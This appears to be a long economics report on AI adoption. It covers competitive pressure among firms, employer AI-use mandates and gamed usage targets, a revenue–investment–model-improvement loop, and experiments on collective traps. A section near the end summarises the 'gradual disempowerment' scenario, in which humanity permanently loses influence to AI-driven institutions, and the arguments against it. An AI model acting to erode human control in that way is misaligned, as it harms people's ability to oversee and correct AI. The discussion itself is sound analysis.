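An earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms gave a weaker result for AI. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, used a Bank of Italy survey to tell firms how many competitors had adopted AI or robots. Firms that learned this became 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robots. Their plans to adopt AI did not change significantly, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

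The two experiments share several researchers, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Cullen and colleagues measured whether firms planned to adopt AI at all. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant effect on whether firms planned to invest anything in AI, but they did find an effect on how much firms planned to spend. Competitors may therefore do more to make a business increase its spending on AI than to make it start.

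Research on older technologies also finds that competitors matter. Machokoto, Gyimah and Ntim, in *Do peer firms influence innovation?*, studied 4,545 American firms between 1968 and 2018 and found that firms innovated more when their peers did, especially in more competitive product markets. The study did not assign information at random, so its evidence of cause and effect is weaker, but it suggests that competitors' influence is not unique to AI.

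### The simpler explanation: AI pays

Businesses may adopt AI mainly because it makes them money. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which classifies research on AI use in organizations, lists several studies that support this. In European and American firms between 2019 and 2024, AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4 per cent, mostly in large firms. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Much of that growth came before today's chatbots existed, so it may not predict well what businesses gain from them.

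The same list includes a study of American businesses in which older establishments lost money on AI at first and gained later. That pattern suggests another explanation for BCG's finding that only 6 per cent of organizations would cut back on AI if it brought no financial benefit within a year. Executives who would keep spending might be afraid of falling behind, or they might reasonably expect the returns to take longer.

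Firms also seem more likely to adopt AI where they can make good use of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that listed companies were more likely to buy OpenAI's business product if they had already spent heavily per employee on research, software or building up their organization. The pattern is less clear when the comparison leaves out technology companies and others that do a lot of research, because only past research spending then has a statistically significant link with adoption.

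Successful companies may also adopt AI because they can afford it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that companies using more AI have higher market values, but the link is much weaker after accounting for lasting differences between companies. The paper takes this as a hint that high value leads to adoption more than the reverse. It also suggests that large companies adopt AI partly because they face more competitive pressure, but it does not test this.

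Evidence that adopting AI is profitable does not rule out the layoff trap, because adoption is also profitable for each firm in the model. Most of these studies compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. If one insurer uses AI to take customers from another, the first looks more successful, although the industry may have gained nothing. To find out whether adoption is collectively wasteful, researchers would need to measure how profits across an industry change once nearly every firm in it uses AI.

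The evidence suggests that businesses adopt AI both because they expect returns and because their competitors are adopting it. Most chief executives in BCG's survey cited expected returns, but the European experiment shows that news about competitors can change how much a firm plans to spend. For many businesses, the two motives are hard to separate even in principle. For example, a shop that could ignore AI while its competitors did may find it worth buying once they use it to cut prices.

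Plans to adopt AI can also change without any news about competitors, and such plans do not always lead to action. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which German tax advisers revised their plans to adopt AI after learning how far it could automate work in their profession. The experiment found no effect on whether their firms advertised a job vacancy between April and August 2025. The European and Italian experiments measured plans, so they cannot show how much planned spending went ahead or whether anyone at those firms lost a job because of it.

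## Workers who use AI because employers require it

A business that buys AI gets little from it unless staff use it. Some employers have therefore introduced AI mandates, which require staff to use AI or rate them by how much they use it. In the consultancy Korn Ferry's *Use AI on the Job—Or Else*, the firm's head of AI strategy, Bryan Ackermann, attributes the trend to "a massive push to prove that AI investments made sense".

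### How a mandate works

The simplest way for employers to require AI use is a written rule. The e-commerce company Shopify told staff in 2025 that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation" of everyone, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt its AI tools (He, Agarwal and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026).

Other employers make workers' use of AI part of performance reviews. In November 2025 Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation from 2026, HR Grapevine (2025) reports. This was nominally a test of results, but staff could also receive labels such as "AI Native" or "AI First" based on how far they had adopted the technology, according to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*. Meta says it never used the labels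 in evaluations.

In February 2026 the consultancy Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that moving into leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI. It also began recording how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) cites an internal email seen by the Financial Times. The policy does not cover staff in 12 European countries, according to HRD's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions*.

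Employers can also change their minds. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews, but dropped the idea within a year (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). In September 2026 Meta removed AI usage from its review criteria. Neither company waited for its competitors to do the same. But an employer gives up little by dropping such a rule, because staff can keep using AI without being required to.

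### Orders, rivalry and fear of replacement

Employees may feel obliged to use AI because their employer orders it, because they are competing with colleagues, or because they fear losing their jobs to a machine. When the pressure comes from an order, only the employer controls it. A worker who ignores the order risks a poor rating or dismissal regardless of what colleagues do, and the pressure ends if the employer withdraws the order.

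Competition between workers can push them to use AI even when their employer doesn't require it. Suppose ten equally good candidates want one promotion, so each has a 10 per cent chance. One of them starts to get more done with AI, which raises that person's chance to 20 per cent and lowers everyone else's to about 9. The others then start using AI too, and each is back at 10 per cent. Any who dislike working with AI are now worse off, but none of them can stop alone without falling behind.

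Fear of replacement may lead some workers to use AI to make themselves more valuable, and others to avoid it so that their employer does not see how much of their job it can do.

These pressures overlap in practice. Accenture's rule is an order, but it also increases rivalry among employees because leadership posts are limited. Managers can also appeal to rivalry without making a rule. Fortune (2026) reports that bosses have long warned slow adopters that colleagues will overtake them.

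### How common each pressure is

Few American workers report explicit orders to use AI. In April 2026, 6 per cent of 2,078 American workers said their employer required them to use it, according to Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*. Another 2 per cent said their employer prohibited it, and 44 per cent had no clear policy or did not know of one. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)*, a June survey of 918 American workers, found that 4 per cent were required to use AI.

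A survey by the recruitment company Howdy.com appears to contradict this, though much of the gap comes from the wording. It found that 75 per cent of full-time professionals were expected to use AI, according to BetaNews' *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are*.

| What workers reported | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| They must use AI | 4% | Omni Calculator |
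| Their employer requires AI use | 6% | Founder Reports |
| They have official AI tools they are expected to use | 22% | Omni Calculator |
| Leaders strongly encourage AI but do not require it | 26% | Omni Calculator |
| They are expected to use AI, "officially or unofficially" | 75% | BetaNews |

Even within Omni Calculator's survey, five times as many workers had tools they were expected to use as said they were ordered to use AI. A strong hint from a manager can feel like an order, so the lowest figures probably understate the pressure from employers. The 75 per cent figure can't correct them because it includes unofficial expectations, which could come from colleagues or customers.

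Founder Reports and Omni Calculator both recruited respondents through Prolific, the platform used for the AI race experiment, and people who take paid online surveys are unusually heavy users of AI. In the Founder Reports survey, 38 per cent used AI for work every day, as did 29 per cent in Omni Calculator's. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports a figure of only 13 per cent from Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 American employees. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, and half of its respondents used AI at work at least a few times a year. Formal mandates may therefore be even rarer in the whole workforce than the two smaller surveys suggest, though even 6 per cent of American workers would be nearly 10 million people.

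Fear of replacement is more common than formal orders to use AI. In Gallup's survey, 18 per cent of employees thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, as did 23 per cent of those in organizations that had adopted AI. Gallup did not link this fear to people's reasons for using AI, so the fear may have had little effect on how much they used it.

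Rivalry is the hardest of the three to measure. Gallup, Founder Reports and Omni Calculator do not report how many workers use AI to keep up with colleagues, so the evidence comes mostly from individual companies such as Meta.

### Pretending to use AI, and secretly avoiding it

In Omni Calculator's survey, 26 per cent of workers had avoided or refused to use AI for a task without telling their manager or team, although only 9 per cent did so regularly. Among workers who limited their use, the most common reasons were pride in doing the work themselves (39 per cent) and distrust of AI's accuracy (33 per cent).

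Forty per cent of senior leaders had secretly avoided AI, compared with 19 per cent of staff without management duties. Leaders were more likely to have AI tools they were expected to use, which may have given them more reason to hide that they weren't using them. They also used AI more often, so they had more occasions to decide against using it.

Fewer people pretend to use AI. In a survey sponsored by Omni Calculator, a calculator website with no obvious stake in the answer, one in ten respondents said they had told someone at work that they used AI for a task they had done themselves. Only 4 per cent chose the same behaviour from a list of ways to resist AI. Because the result changed this much with the question, it supports only a rough estimate.

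Howdy.com's figure of 16 per cent is even weaker evidence. BetaNews reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 professionals but does not say how it found them. In the same survey, 92 per cent generally agreed with their leaders' approach to AI, so the survey is poor evidence of widespread resistance among workers.

### When usage becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If nobody rewards AI use, heavy use suggests that staff find AI helpful. Once usage affects their ratings, staff can raise their usage without doing more useful work, and the employer loses a way of telling whether AI helps.

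Some employers measure workers' AI use in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and that AI companies charge business customers for. A Meta employee built a leaderboard of the company's top 250 token users, with titles such as "Token Legend", Munis reports. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage targets.

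The employee deleted the leaderboard in April 2026 after details leaked, and a few months later Meta began rationing staff use of AI, according to UNN's *Meta is imposing its new AI agent on employees*. Other technology companies were also trying to cut back as their bills rose, according to The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026).

How much waste a usage target causes depends on its design. An employee can meet a weekly log-in target by opening the tool and closing it again, which is pointless but costs the employer little. When employees are ranked by the tokens they use, usage has no upper limit, because each person has to use more than the others to rank higher, and the employer pays for all of it. Usage targets can also penalize people for reasons unrelated to their work. About two dozen people whom Meta laid off in May have sued the company, and some say they were disadvantaged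 because they could not build up usage while on medical or family leave. Meta denies the allegations.

Some Meta employees welcomed the September change because they no longer felt pressure to use AI where it made no sense. But their token use kept growing as they tried Hatch, a new AI agent that can operate a computer. Although Meta was still encouraging them to experiment, the growth suggests that much of their AI use did not depend on the review criteria.

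Required use may also create extra work for colleagues. In the Founder Reports survey, 73 per cent of workers whose employers required AI had needed to fix or redo a colleague's work because it relied too heavily on AI, compared with 30 per cent of those whose employers had no AI policy. The requirement may not be the cause, since people in workplaces that require AI probably encounter much more AI-written material. The 73 per cent figure is also based on only about 125 people, if 6 per cent of the sample faced a requirement.

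### A company that ordered twice the output

An employer can instead set a target for what staff produce with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. Splitting their work into smaller changes could help developers meet this target, but wasting tokens would not.

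He and colleagues obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using it, adjusting for changes in coworkers' output over the same months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. At the level of use in April 2026, the estimated gain was 46 per cent. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two alternative methods put the average gain at 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was significant at the 5 per cent level. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may have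 used it most.

Output barely changed when the company ordered its staff to use AI, so the order alone did not make them faster. The order may still have mattered, because many developers began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the months that followed. But the company also gave its staff AI tools without spending limits, and some developers had started before the order, so He and colleagues do not estimate the order's effect separately.

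The typical pull request grew from 35 lines of code to 61, so the developers do not seem to have cheated by splitting their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, although the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent.

However, the target did not cover how the company checked its code, which also changed. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many defects and hard-to-maintain code would not show up in that measure. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July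 2025 and April 2026.

He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. A mandate at a company with older software and a tight budget would probably produce smaller gains.

### More code, but not as much more software

Developers can double their code changes without delivering twice as much software to customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

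| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks because people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, code and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output *Y* of one stage is

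*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code coming in and *H* is the human effort available to deal with it. Starting with both at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent, because human effort has not changed.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. This suggests that many of the extra apps found few users.

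An employer that sets a target for pull requests is therefore measuring a stage where AI helps far more than it does with finished releases. A token count is even less closely related to what customers buy. But a release can contain more improvements than before, and the study does not cover software written for internal use or for other businesses. It therefore cannot show how much extra value the company that doubled its pull requests delivered.

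### How many workers use AI by choice

Most workers who use AI are not required to. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 52 per cent of American employees used AI at work by the second quarter of 2026. If 6 per cent of all employees were required to use it and all complied, they would make up about 12 per cent of users. Many workers can also still decline. Founder Reports notes that among employees who had AI tools at work but did not use them, 46 per cent told Gallup they preferred to keep working as they did.

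Mandates matter more in technology and consulting, where most of the well-documented cases come from, though the surveys do not show how common mandates are in each industry. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 76 per cent of technology employees used AI in August 2025, compared with 58 per cent in finance and 57 per cent in professional services. High use does not prove that employers required it. Technology workers, for example, have some of the best reasons to use AI willingly. Of employees who used AI for coding, 77 per cent told Gallup that it made them more productive, compared with 68 per cent of those who used it for writing and editing.

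Surveys suggest that workers more often use AI because they find it useful than because their employers require it. In organizations that had adopted AI, 65 per cent of employees said in February 2026 that it had improved their productivity, and fewer than one in ten reported a negative effect. BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) surveyed 11,749 white-collar workers, managers and leaders in many countries. Of the regular users, 67 per cent said they enjoyed their work more since adopting AI, although 41 per cent reported more mental strain.

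People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial that He and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. Workers who make this mistake are still using AI by choice.

Among workers who used AI for only one or two purposes, 45 per cent reported a gain in productivity, compared with 90 per cent of those who used it for seven or more. Those in the first group who did not report a gain may be experimenting, or they may be using AI because their employer seems to want it.

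Omni Calculator asked workers how they would do their core work if they could choose. Six per cent would use AI for everything they could, and 28 per cent would use it to save time even if they had to fix its mistakes. Forty-two per cent would use it only for small tasks, and 22 per cent would do the work themselves even if it took longer.

In the same survey, 19 per cent of workers had not used AI for work in the previous month. Depending on how many of them were among the 22 per cent who would rather work without it, between about 3 and 22 per cent of workers were using AI despite that preference. The figure is probably nearer 3 per cent, since people who prefer to work without AI are less likely to use it. Pressure may have a wider effect on the 42 per cent who want AI only for small tasks, because an employer can push them to use it for more of their work than they would choose.

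## How the links strengthen one another

When an employer pushes its staff to use more AI, it usually pays AI developers more. Investors value developers partly on that revenue, and high valuations help developers raise money for computing power. With more computing power they can train stronger models, which may make it harder for the next business to go without AI. The consultancy McKinsey describes much the same loop, in which better models encourage adoption, adoption attracts investment, and investment pays for research that improves the models further.

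Through this loop, each actor adds to the pressure on others it never deals with. An insurer that buys AI to keep up with a competitor does not mean to hurry Anthropic, but its payments help push the company to move faster.

### From use to revenue to stronger models

The link from use to revenue is the best documented. Nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed in May and June 2026 said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*.

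Most adopting businesses contribute little of this money. Ramp, a corporate card company that tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, found that 1 per cent of companies accounted for 80 per cent of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Ramp's customers include many fast-growing technology companies, so spending may be less concentrated among other businesses. If the figure is roughly right, the loop depends far more on a few hundred heavy users than on the typical business that buys AI because its competitors did.

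In November, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). At that multiple, an extra $1 billion of annual sales would support about $40 billion of market value. The multiple depends on investors expecting rapid growth, so a slowdown in sales could lower it as well.

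The valuation then let Anthropic raise $93.5 billion in its public offering, including the extra shares the underwriters bought. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom*, puts the total the company raised at more than $120 billion. Much of the money will probably go on computing power, Anthropic's largest expense.

Customers also directly create a need for computing power. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but had seen something more like eightyfold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*

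It is harder to tell how much the extra chips improve the models. McKinsey reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably handle, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. More computing power contributed, but so did better research methods and AI's growing role in the research.

Stronger models plausibly put more pressure on businesses that hold out against buying AI, but there is little evidence that they do. Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* quotes Will Wilson, who runs the software start-up Antithesis, as saying that companies have to use the developers' products "to stay in the race", although this means sending valuable information to a possible competitor. Ramp's data give less support. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose by only 0.62 percentage points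 that month, to 55.9 per cent. A month is a short time for companies to react, but evidently the new model did not push many of them to buy at once.

A new model may shift spending from one developer to another. Astra soon accounted for about 13 per cent of the business AI spending that Ramp tracked, compared with about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Some investors began to reconsider Anthropic's position. Soon after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three people cited by The Standard. The company was still evaluating the model's safety, but its customers, investors and rival were giving it reasons to hurry.

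### How a loop amplifies a push

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fall in the price of AI gives adopting businesses a push of 1. They pass on 0.8 of it to investors by spending more on AI. Investors pass on 0.7 of what they receive by giving developers more money, and developers pass on 0.9 of that by releasing stronger models. The businesses then receive a further push of

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504.

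This second push goes round the loop too and returns as 0.254, then as 0.128, and so on. The total push on the businesses is

1 + 0.504 + 0.504² + … = 1/(1 − 0.504),

or about twice the original push.

| Share passed on by businesses, investors and developers | Returned after one lap | Total effect of a push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.504 | 2.0 |
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.252 | 1.3 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.857 | 7.0 |
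| 0.475, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.429 | 1.8 |
| 1.1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | Grows without limit |

If businesses became choosier and passed on 0.4 instead of 0.8, the total would fall from about 2.0 to 1.3, even if investors and developers responded as before. Halving either of the other shares would have the same effect, because the three multiply. Halving one share matters even more in a strong loop, where it cuts the total from 7.0 to 1.8. But even if a share fell to zero, the original push of 1 would remain, because businesses will still buy AI if it is useful and cheap.

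If a loop returns less than it receives, the effect of a single push levels off, because each pass adds less than the one before. Rapid growth in AI does not show that the real loop returns as much as it receives, because even a weak loop keeps growing as long as cheaper chips and new research methods keep adding pushes from outside. How much the real loop returns is unknown.

The links also weaken as the loop meets physical limits. McKinsey reports that a new American power plant takes a median of about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025. In July New York's governor signed the first statewide freeze on permits for large data centres. These obstacles weaken the loop without any agreement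 between rivals, because money does less to produce stronger models when developers cannot turn it into computing power.

### Savings, public budgets and start-ups

The longer the loop runs, the more people stand to lose if it slows. Shares make up more than 40 per cent of American households' financial assets, the highest proportion since records began in the 1950s, according to Exame's *Americanos nunca estiveram tão expostos à bolsa* (2026). Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI. If households hold a typical mix of shares, about a sixth of their financial assets depends on those expectations.

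Many of these savers never decided to invest in AI. About 54 per cent of American households have a 401(k), a workplace retirement account, and more than 80 per cent of the plans put members into a ready-made fund unless they choose otherwise. Black Enterprise's *AI-Boom Could Put Americans’ 401(k) Savings At Risk* (2026) explains that many retirement funds follow stock indexes, so large technology companies make up more of the funds' value as those companies' share prices rise. Established companies' profits also partly reflect AI valuations. Nearly $17 billion of Amazon's roughly $30 billion in first-quarter net income came from a rise in the estimated value of its stake in Anthropic.

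American state and local pension funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, according to figures from the Equable Institute, a pension research group, cited in *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026). Their largest AI holding is the chipmaker Nvidia. Its shares fell by 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November, but they make up only about 2.5 per cent of the average fund, so the fall cost that fund little more than 1 per cent of its assets. If all the AI-related holdings halved in value, the funds would lose about 5 per cent of their assets, or some $320 billion. Anthony Randazzo, who runs the institute, says taxpayers and public services such as schools would bear the cost of such losses first.

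Governments have other financial stakes too. Sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds worldwide put about $66 billion into AI and digitalization in 2025, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC cited in Portfolio.hu's *Nincs megállás* (2026). Some American towns may need revenue from data centres to repay their debts. In CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure*, Andy Goldberg of Nomura Asset Management points to municipal bonds whose credit ratings may depend on revenue from data-centre construction.

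Officials responsible for pensions and budgets have a reason to resist a slowdown that might depress AI shares. These figures show how much governments could lose, but they are not evidence that any government has rejected a slowdown for this reason. Trump talked about China when he rejected one in September.

Start-ups that build products on a developer's models depend on that developer more directly. Anthropic quietly reduced the performance of Claude Fable 5 for customers who used it to build their own AI software or hardware, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. After a backlash, it agreed to tell customers when they were getting a weaker model. A start-up may also plan a product that will work well only with the next model. If that model is delayed, the start-up could run out of money before it has anything to sell.

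Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the September 2026 talk of pacing alarmed some of the two developers' start-up customers. If one developer pauses alone, its customers can move to another. David Zhu, chief executive of the sales start-up Reevo, said his company was shifting from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's because of cost and because it wanted to rely less on any one supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Customers could not escape a joint pause by switching, so those who need better models have more reason to oppose one. Other start-ups might welcome a pause, since a developer's next product could replace theirs.

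### Gradual disempowerment

So far the loop has needed people as customers, workers and savers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that if competition continues once AI can take over most of what people do, humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions such as companies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to follow. If governments come to rely on taxing AI instead of citizens' work, they have less reason to give citizens a say. As AI produces more of what people read and watch, they could find it harder to organize against these changes. Each step may make sense to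 whoever takes it, and each makes the others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making every AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent these changes.

Work could begin to drift from human values before AI does it alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less well, a growing amount of important work will depart from those values.

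The main criticism of the scenario is that people would notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it includes feedback that worsens the danger but leaves out forces that would limit it, such as political conflict or organized resistance. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Opposition to data centres supports this criticism. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments listen to such opposition partly because they still need their citizens' work and taxes, and that resistance may come too late if people wait until they have lost this leverage.

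*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, raises a different objection, which is that even if wages disappear, some people will still own capital and governments can tax whatever AI earns. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could also coordinate fairly easily before they lost control themselves. On this view, if AI does what people want, a small elite is more likely to end up with nearly all the power. A reply, *Also very rough response*, doubts that index funds could give people a secure share of such an economy. The dispute matters little for most people, who would lose their influence in either case.

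### Where the loop can reverse

A loop also amplifies bad news. With the numbers in the first row of the table, a shock that initially reduces the pressure on businesses by 1 eventually reduces it by about 2.

Such a shock could come from customers who find that AI does not pay. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then set spending tiers for some tools, according to Quartz (2026). Quartz also quotes a consultant who said some clients were holding back until they could prove a return. Ramp recorded almost no growth in spending on AI models in August and September, although use kept rising. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, mainly blames falling prices, which can keep revenue from rising with use even when customers are happy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, not far above the rate it had reached by the end of July, which is consistent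 with a slowdown late in the quarter.

A fall in share prices, which can happen even if sales hold up, can slow rival AI developers in the United States and China at once. No developer can do that by stopping alone. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut, its shares lost about 9 per cent and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.3 per cent. Weinberg reports that OpenAI and other AI start-ups may now find it harder to go public, and that established companies may struggle to raise money for expansion. Chinese developers face the same problem. Shares in Z.AI fell more than 85 per cent from their June peak, according to The Straits Times' *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026).

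A fall in prices would slow some developers more than others. Anthropic had already raised its money, while OpenAI had put off its listing until at least 2027. A developer that runs short of cash might also rush a product to market or cut its safety work, so the fall could slow data-centre construction and still make the remaining competition more reckless.

Overlapping investments could make a fall in funding spread faster between AI companies. The investment firm Coatue co-led a $2.3 billion funding round for Cursor, a coding-tool company that buys access to Anthropic's models. Three months later, Coatue helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, Freedom Bunker reports. If investors stopped funding companies like Cursor, Anthropic could lose revenue and investors at the same time.

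Savers have so far limited the fall in share prices. They put more than $141 billion into American share funds in the month to 18 November, even as the S&P 500 fell by 3.4 per cent, Exame reports. Some of this money comes automatically from pay. The asset manager Schroders estimates that if job losses halved the retirement contributions most exposed to AI, savers would buy $100 billion to $150 billion less in American shares each year, according to Business Today's *Wall Street faces $300 billion AI risk*. Replacing well-paid workers with AI could therefore weaken demand for the shares that help to fund AI, much as layoffs reduce firms' sales in the automation model.

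A serious accident could weaken several links at once. McKinsey warns that a single large cyberattack using AI could provoke a public backlash and stricter rules, slowing adoption far beyond the companies involved. The July breach at OpenAI led the company to pause some training, but it was not large enough to have these wider effects, and customers kept buying. In September, users of the model marketplace OpenRouter spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's, for the first time in more than two and a half years.

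## Whether the result is one that nobody wants

Customers kept buying AI after the July breach at OpenAI, but people can buy a product and still wish that nobody had it. In the same way, a company that goes on building AI reveals what it prefers while its rivals build, and it might choose differently if it could choose for all of them. To find out whether people are trapped, researchers have to ask two questions:

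1. Given what others are doing, would you go ahead or hold back?
2. If you could decide for everyone, yourself included, would you have everyone go ahead or everyone hold back?

Someone who would go ahead in the first case but hold everyone back in the second is trapped, while someone who would go ahead in both wants what is happening.

### The test on social media

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students both questions about TikTok and Instagram. They were looking for a "product market trap", a product that people use because others do, though they would prefer that nobody had it.

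Each student first named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The experimenters later drew an amount at random and offered it only to students who had asked for no more than that. A student who exaggerated could miss an offer they would have liked, so it was in their interest to answer honestly. The students then valued their account again, supposing that the experimenters would ask the other participants at their university to deactivate theirs too. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants at their university, including themselves, to lose access.

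The table gives average values from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues' (2026) policy brief on the experiment, *Product market traps in social media*. A negative value means that the average student would pay that amount to have the platform switched off.

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own accounts, with others staying | $55 | $47 |
| Users' own accounts, with some others leaving | $39 | $37 |
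| Access for the whole campus, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Access for the whole campus, with non-users' answers included | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user would have to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 for everyone to quit. The $79 difference is roughly how much worse it is to be without TikTok when others have it than when nobody does. A conventional measure of customers' benefit would count only the $55.

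Suppose that using a platform is worth 20 to a student, and that staying off it is worth 60 if no classmates use it and 1 less for every per cent who join. Once more than 40 per cent have joined, the student does better by joining too, but ends up with 20 instead of 60. People who like the platform for its own sake join first, and those who join later are more likely to be trapped.

Users differed more than the averages suggest. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative monetary value on campus-wide access, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Some may want a month's break but not a permanent end. For Instagram, 46 per cent of users gave a negative value, so by that measure most were not trapped, even though the average was below zero. By contrast, only 5 per cent wanted a world without Maps, which the experimenters included because it has no social side.

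### Parents and AI for homework

The closest test for AI concerns teenagers' schoolwork. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues published the study in PNAS in 2026 as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, after a fuller working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). The two main experiments involved 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The main figures come from the first, which involved 993 US parents.

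Parents stated the most money they would give up for their child to have a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60. One in every hundred participants received either the subscription or a cash bonus of a randomly drawn amount. They got the subscription if they had valued it at more than the bonus, and the cash otherwise, so parents did best by answering truthfully. About half of the people who started the study failed a question about this rule and could not continue.

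In ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), each parent said how much they would pay in four cases, where 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points. From the 20 per cent case to the 80 per cent case, it rose by around $11, or more than 60 per cent, which implies that parents would pay roughly $18 in the first and $29 in the last.

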